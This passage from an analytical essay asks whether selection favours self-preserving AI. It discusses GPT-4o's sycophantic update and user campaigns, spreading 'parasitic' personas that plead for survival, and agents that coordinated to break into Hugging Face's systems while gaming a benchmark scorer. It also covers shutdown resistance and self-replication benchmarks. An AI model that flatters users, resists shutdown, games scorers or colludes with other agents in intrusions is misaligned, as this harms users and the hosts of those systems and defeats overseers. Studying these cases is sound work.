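A model that is only playing a role can still do damage if it has access to real tools. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is otherwise sceptical of survival instincts in AI, told Quanta Magazine that such a system could cause a catastrophe if it had access to someone's bank account. Boudry also accepts that a model mimicking deceptive people can be worrying. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason to study how agents help each other.

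In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article, one commenter argued that a model can be dangerous without a lasting motive to survive. If it works out afresh in every conversation that a shutdown would interfere with its task, it will resist as regularly as if it had always wanted to survive. Clear instructions stopped the resistance in the maths test, but developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that the difference between a lasting motive and a goal taken from instructions is crucial, because people can correct the latter by adding that human approval always comes first. He admitted that this general rule probably would not have worked in the maths test, where the model often took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle.

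## What selects among AI systems in use

The shutdown and blackmail tests measure how models react to a threat, but they don't show whether those reactions help a model stay in use. That depends on the people who keep, change and copy models after release, and these people want different things.

| Who decides | What varies | What later versions inherit | What decides which variants continue |
|---|---|---|---|
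| Developers | Candidate versions of a model | Parameters, training data and methods | Test results, safety checks, cost and popularity |
| Users | The models a company offers | Nothing directly, though developers may imitate a popular model | Whether people keep choosing a model |
| Outsiders | Modified copies and imitations | The parameters if they are public, otherwise only text and style | Whether someone takes the trouble to copy a variant |

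### Developers' choices and the flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chooses new versions of the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones into a candidate. The candidate answers standard sets of questions and goes through safety tests, and experienced staff talk to it to check for problems. A small number of users then receive it in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of users of the existing version. By spring 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, which it had launched a year earlier.

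This procedure meets Lewontin's conditions, and people decide at every step, so it belongs to the breeder scenario. In April 2025 it favoured a trait OpenAI did not want, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a training reward based on whether users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

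In a made-up example, a user asks a model about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatteringly. The main reward is 0.8 for the honest answer and 0.6 for the flattering one, while the reward from users' clicks is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If clicks make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training therefore favours honesty when *w* is below one third and flattery when it is above, even if nobody decided to favour flattery.

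User approval had already shaped the model in training. Approval in the A/B test then helped the model replace the previous version, and only this second step was selection between variants. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and launched the update because the users who tried it liked it.

The rollout began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. The episode supports Drexler's and Hendrycks's expectation that selection will produce systems that please people more than is good for them. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the developers noticed the unwanted trait and removed it within days. However, flattery is easy to notice because it appears in ordinary conversations from the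 first day, and a rare fault could have survived much longer.

The update is weak evidence about survival drives. Its flattery helped it reach the public, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model tried to stay in use. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

### Users who wanted a model back

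The earlier version of GPT-4o also had devoted users, many of whom protested when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 on releasing GPT-5. Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says some users had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. Others had become attached to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style.

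The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". OpenAI removed GPT-4o despite the protest. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still described GPT-4o as available through the company's API, the service that lets outside programmers build on its models. OpenAI was therefore still running GPT-4o, but no longer in the product where people had become attached to it.

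OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because non-paying users could no longer choose it. Still, it shows that a small, determined group can delay a developer's decision but not permanently reverse it. If a product has 100 million daily users, 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people, which is enough for a noisy campaign but perhaps not enough to pay for keeping an old model.

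Attachment of this kind could affect many other models. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33 per cent of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. It also found that negative posts in an online community for the companion app CharacterAI rose sharply whenever the service failed. Some users described symptoms of withdrawal.

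A model that people would miss has an advantage over an equally capable one they wouldn't, at least while companies listen to their customers. This corresponds to the effect on use in the small model of selection described earlier. But the campaign for GPT-4o kept an existing model in service and produced no new variants. For the trait of being missed to evolve, developers would have to build later models from the ones people had missed, or train new ones to resemble them.

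### Copies made by outsiders

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users set out to recreate the model themselves. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameters, so outsiders can only imitate it, for instance by instructing another model to write in the same style. The imitation inherits some of GPT-4o's manner, perhaps including the warmth that made people want it, but little of what produces that manner.

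Heredity is much stronger when outsiders can copy a model's published parameters exactly. To find out what these outsiders select for, someone would have to trace which versions descend from which and why people built on them. The DIY versions of GPT-4o show that users sometimes want to preserve a model's personality, but not how many of these versions lasted or whether anyone built on them.

### Personas that spread by text

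Users can also copy the text given to a chatbot, which is much smaller than a model and partly determines the chatbot's *persona*, the character it plays. Anyone can save this text and post it online. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes personas that seemed to spread this way, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

Users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being, often with its own name. These personas wrote mystical texts about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and many campaigned for AI rights. Users posted these texts, often on several forums at once. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", longer records of one persona that allowed it to continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about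 half produced such a persona.

Lopez calls many of these personas parasites because they reinforced their users' false beliefs while the users helped them spread. Biological parasites don't need to intend harm, and Lopez thinks the personas most likely didn't intend it either. Lopez also found harmless cases. The effects on users ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that if the comparison with parasites is correct, the pattern of text is what gets copied, and the persona is more like a symptom. Users may be more likely to save and share a prompt if the persona it produces begs them not to let it disappear. Pleas for survival could then become more common, even if no persona lasted beyond its conversation and no model had a lasting motive. Douglas adds that personas that appear to suffer might spread better for the same reason,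 so a persona's kindness or distress is little evidence of how harmful the pattern behind it is.

This would be natural selection for self-preserving behaviour, acting on text instead of on models. Variation is the easiest of Lewontin's conditions to meet, since users write many different seeds and edit each other's. Differential reproduction is plausible, because some seeds surely attract more imitators than others, but Lopez did not count how many new personas each seed produced.

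Heredity is the most doubtful condition. A user can copy a seed exactly, but the resulting persona must also resemble the seed's source more than it resembles other personas. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and cites users who were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. If GPT-4o tends to produce spirals whenever someone encourages it to be mystical, two personas can be alike without one descending from the other.

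An experiment could test whether personas write about spirals because of the model or because of the seed. Researchers could start 100 conversations from a seed whose original persona wrote about spirals and 100 from a seed whose persona didn't. If 80 personas in each group wrote about spirals, the theme would come from the model, and selection among seeds could not make it more common. If 90 did in the first group and 40 in the second, the seeds would be passing the theme on.

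The timing also suggests that OpenAI's decisions mattered a great deal. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a sudden increase at the beginning of April and a decline in August. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late March, just before the increase, and the decline began when it first withdrew the model. In April it also let ChatGPT remember past chats, which some users thought had helped. A change in the model seems to have started the increase, though seeds may have spread the personas further.

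Selection would have had little time to work in any case. About 18 weeks passed between the start of April and GPT-4o's withdrawal, which is 18 generations if a seed took a week to pass from one user to the next. In that time, a variant with a 10 per cent advantage that began as one in 10,000 would have reached only about one in 1,800, so weak selection would have been almost impossible to see. Strong selection should have left obvious winners, since a variant that started equally rare but doubled its odds every week would have reached 96 per cent.

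Lopez's way of collecting cases makes it hard to tell which personas selection favors. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and published no systematic counts. A search of a public forum mostly finds personas whose users post a lot. A persona that asked its user to keep it secret would be missing from the sample, however common it was.

Douglas predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains of persona should appear by late 2026, with those in long private relationships less harmful than those that spread through public posts. A private persona depends on its user staying well enough to keep coming back, whereas a public one depends on the user only long enough to post. Better data could test this prediction, and if the personas still all look alike by then, that would count against strong selection. Douglas admits that strains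 may take longer to appear if few people are involved, and that users can mix texts from different personas, so strains may never become as distinct as species of parasite.

One commenter on Lopez's article objected that the word "parasite" distracts from users' reasons for spreading these texts. Many probably do so because they believe that a conscious being needs their help. The commenter compared calling them infected hosts to describing Christianity as a text that copies itself, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another commenter replied that claims of sentience can spread whether or not they are true. Both can be right, because a user's belief explains why they share a particular text, and selection could explain why texts that inspire that belief become common. Predicting which texts will spread still requires knowing what persuades users.

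### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

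The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined, allowing several motives per agent. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as wanting to find solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the counts are rough.

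A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* commented that the agents had shown functional self-preservation and replication. The motives Wijk and colleagues found do not support this claim. An agent that wants a passing score has a reason to investigate the scorer whether or not it cares about running afterwards. Some agents even carried out risky experiments that ended their own runs, because the results would be useful to others. This is evidence against a strong drive to keep running.

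Most of the cooperation can also be explained without a social motive, because the agents faced the same scorer and a discovery by one could help them all. Strangers stuck behind a fallen tree will likewise move it together without feeling any loyalty to each other.

The agents that gave up their own chances are harder to explain this way. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were helping peers or the "collective", although it would bring them no benefit. But many had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by 5 percentage points each. It gives up 0.01 expected passes and the others gain 10, so it would have reason to help if it cared about another agent's success more than a thousandth as much as its own. Such a sacrifice suggests some concern for others, or obedience to their requests, but is little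 guide to how strong that concern is.

Training could also have produced the agents' readiness to help. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but they did not investigate this further. Agents on the board also gave each other assignments, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat these like instructions from a person. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, so their cooperation resembles what Hendrycks expects between copies. But the agents had no offspring, and no history of copies helping each other had shaped them the way natural selection has shaped worker bees.

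Coordination in one incident, however extensive, can't establish a social drive, which would have to appear in other situations too. Researchers could test whether these models help other agents when they have no common goal, when nobody asks them to and when helping puts them at a substantial disadvantage. They could also compare copies of the model with unrelated models and with people.

The messages came closer to meeting the conditions for selection than the agents did. One agent set up a personal inbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. Another had the same idea independently a few hours later, and the practice then spread, in at least one case because an agent saw an inbox and copied it. A later group of agents found the board after the first group had gone and took up another of its conventions. Short-lived agents can therefore pass habits to later ones through text. These habits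 were useful for the agents' work, and some agents invented them independently, so it is hard to say how much they spread by copying.

### Can AI systems sustain their own numbers?

OpenAI launched the agents in the Hugging Face incident. When many of them stopped at the same time on 12 July, activity on the message board fell sharply, whereas a self-sustaining population would have replaced the agents that stopped.

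The AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark measures some of the skills a model would need to copy itself. The model would have to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own parameters, install them on another machine, and keep the copy running there. In the third quarter of 2025, the five leading models tested did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* summarised the results as fast increases in self-replication capabilities, but the institute stresses that it saw these improvements only in controlled, simplified environments.

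A few weak skills can hold back the whole process. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of success at each of the first two steps and a 20 per cent chance at each of the last two, it completes all four in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 2.6 per cent of attempts. Its copies would then have to make about 40 attempts each, on average, before someone deleted them, or their number would shrink. If the chance of success at the last two steps rose to 50 per cent, about seven attempts would be enough. Modest progress on the weakest skills could therefore matter more than further progress on the strongest. (These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely.)

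The institute warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate outside the laboratory, or that it would try to without being told. Real defenders look for intruders and shut them out, and real providers of computing power may ask who is paying. But models have improved quickly in the past year, so low scores from 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Neither side in the PNAS exchange claims that a self-sustaining population exists. Müller and colleagues write that evolvable AI "may soon emerge", and Boudry discusses what might happen if AI systems ever started replicating in the wild. The unauthorised copies that Müller and colleagues cite show that a model can produce a copy, but not that a population of copies has persisted and evolved. Such a population could in principle exist undetected, but it would need computing power that somebody pays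 for, and machine owners have a reason to find out what is using their machines.
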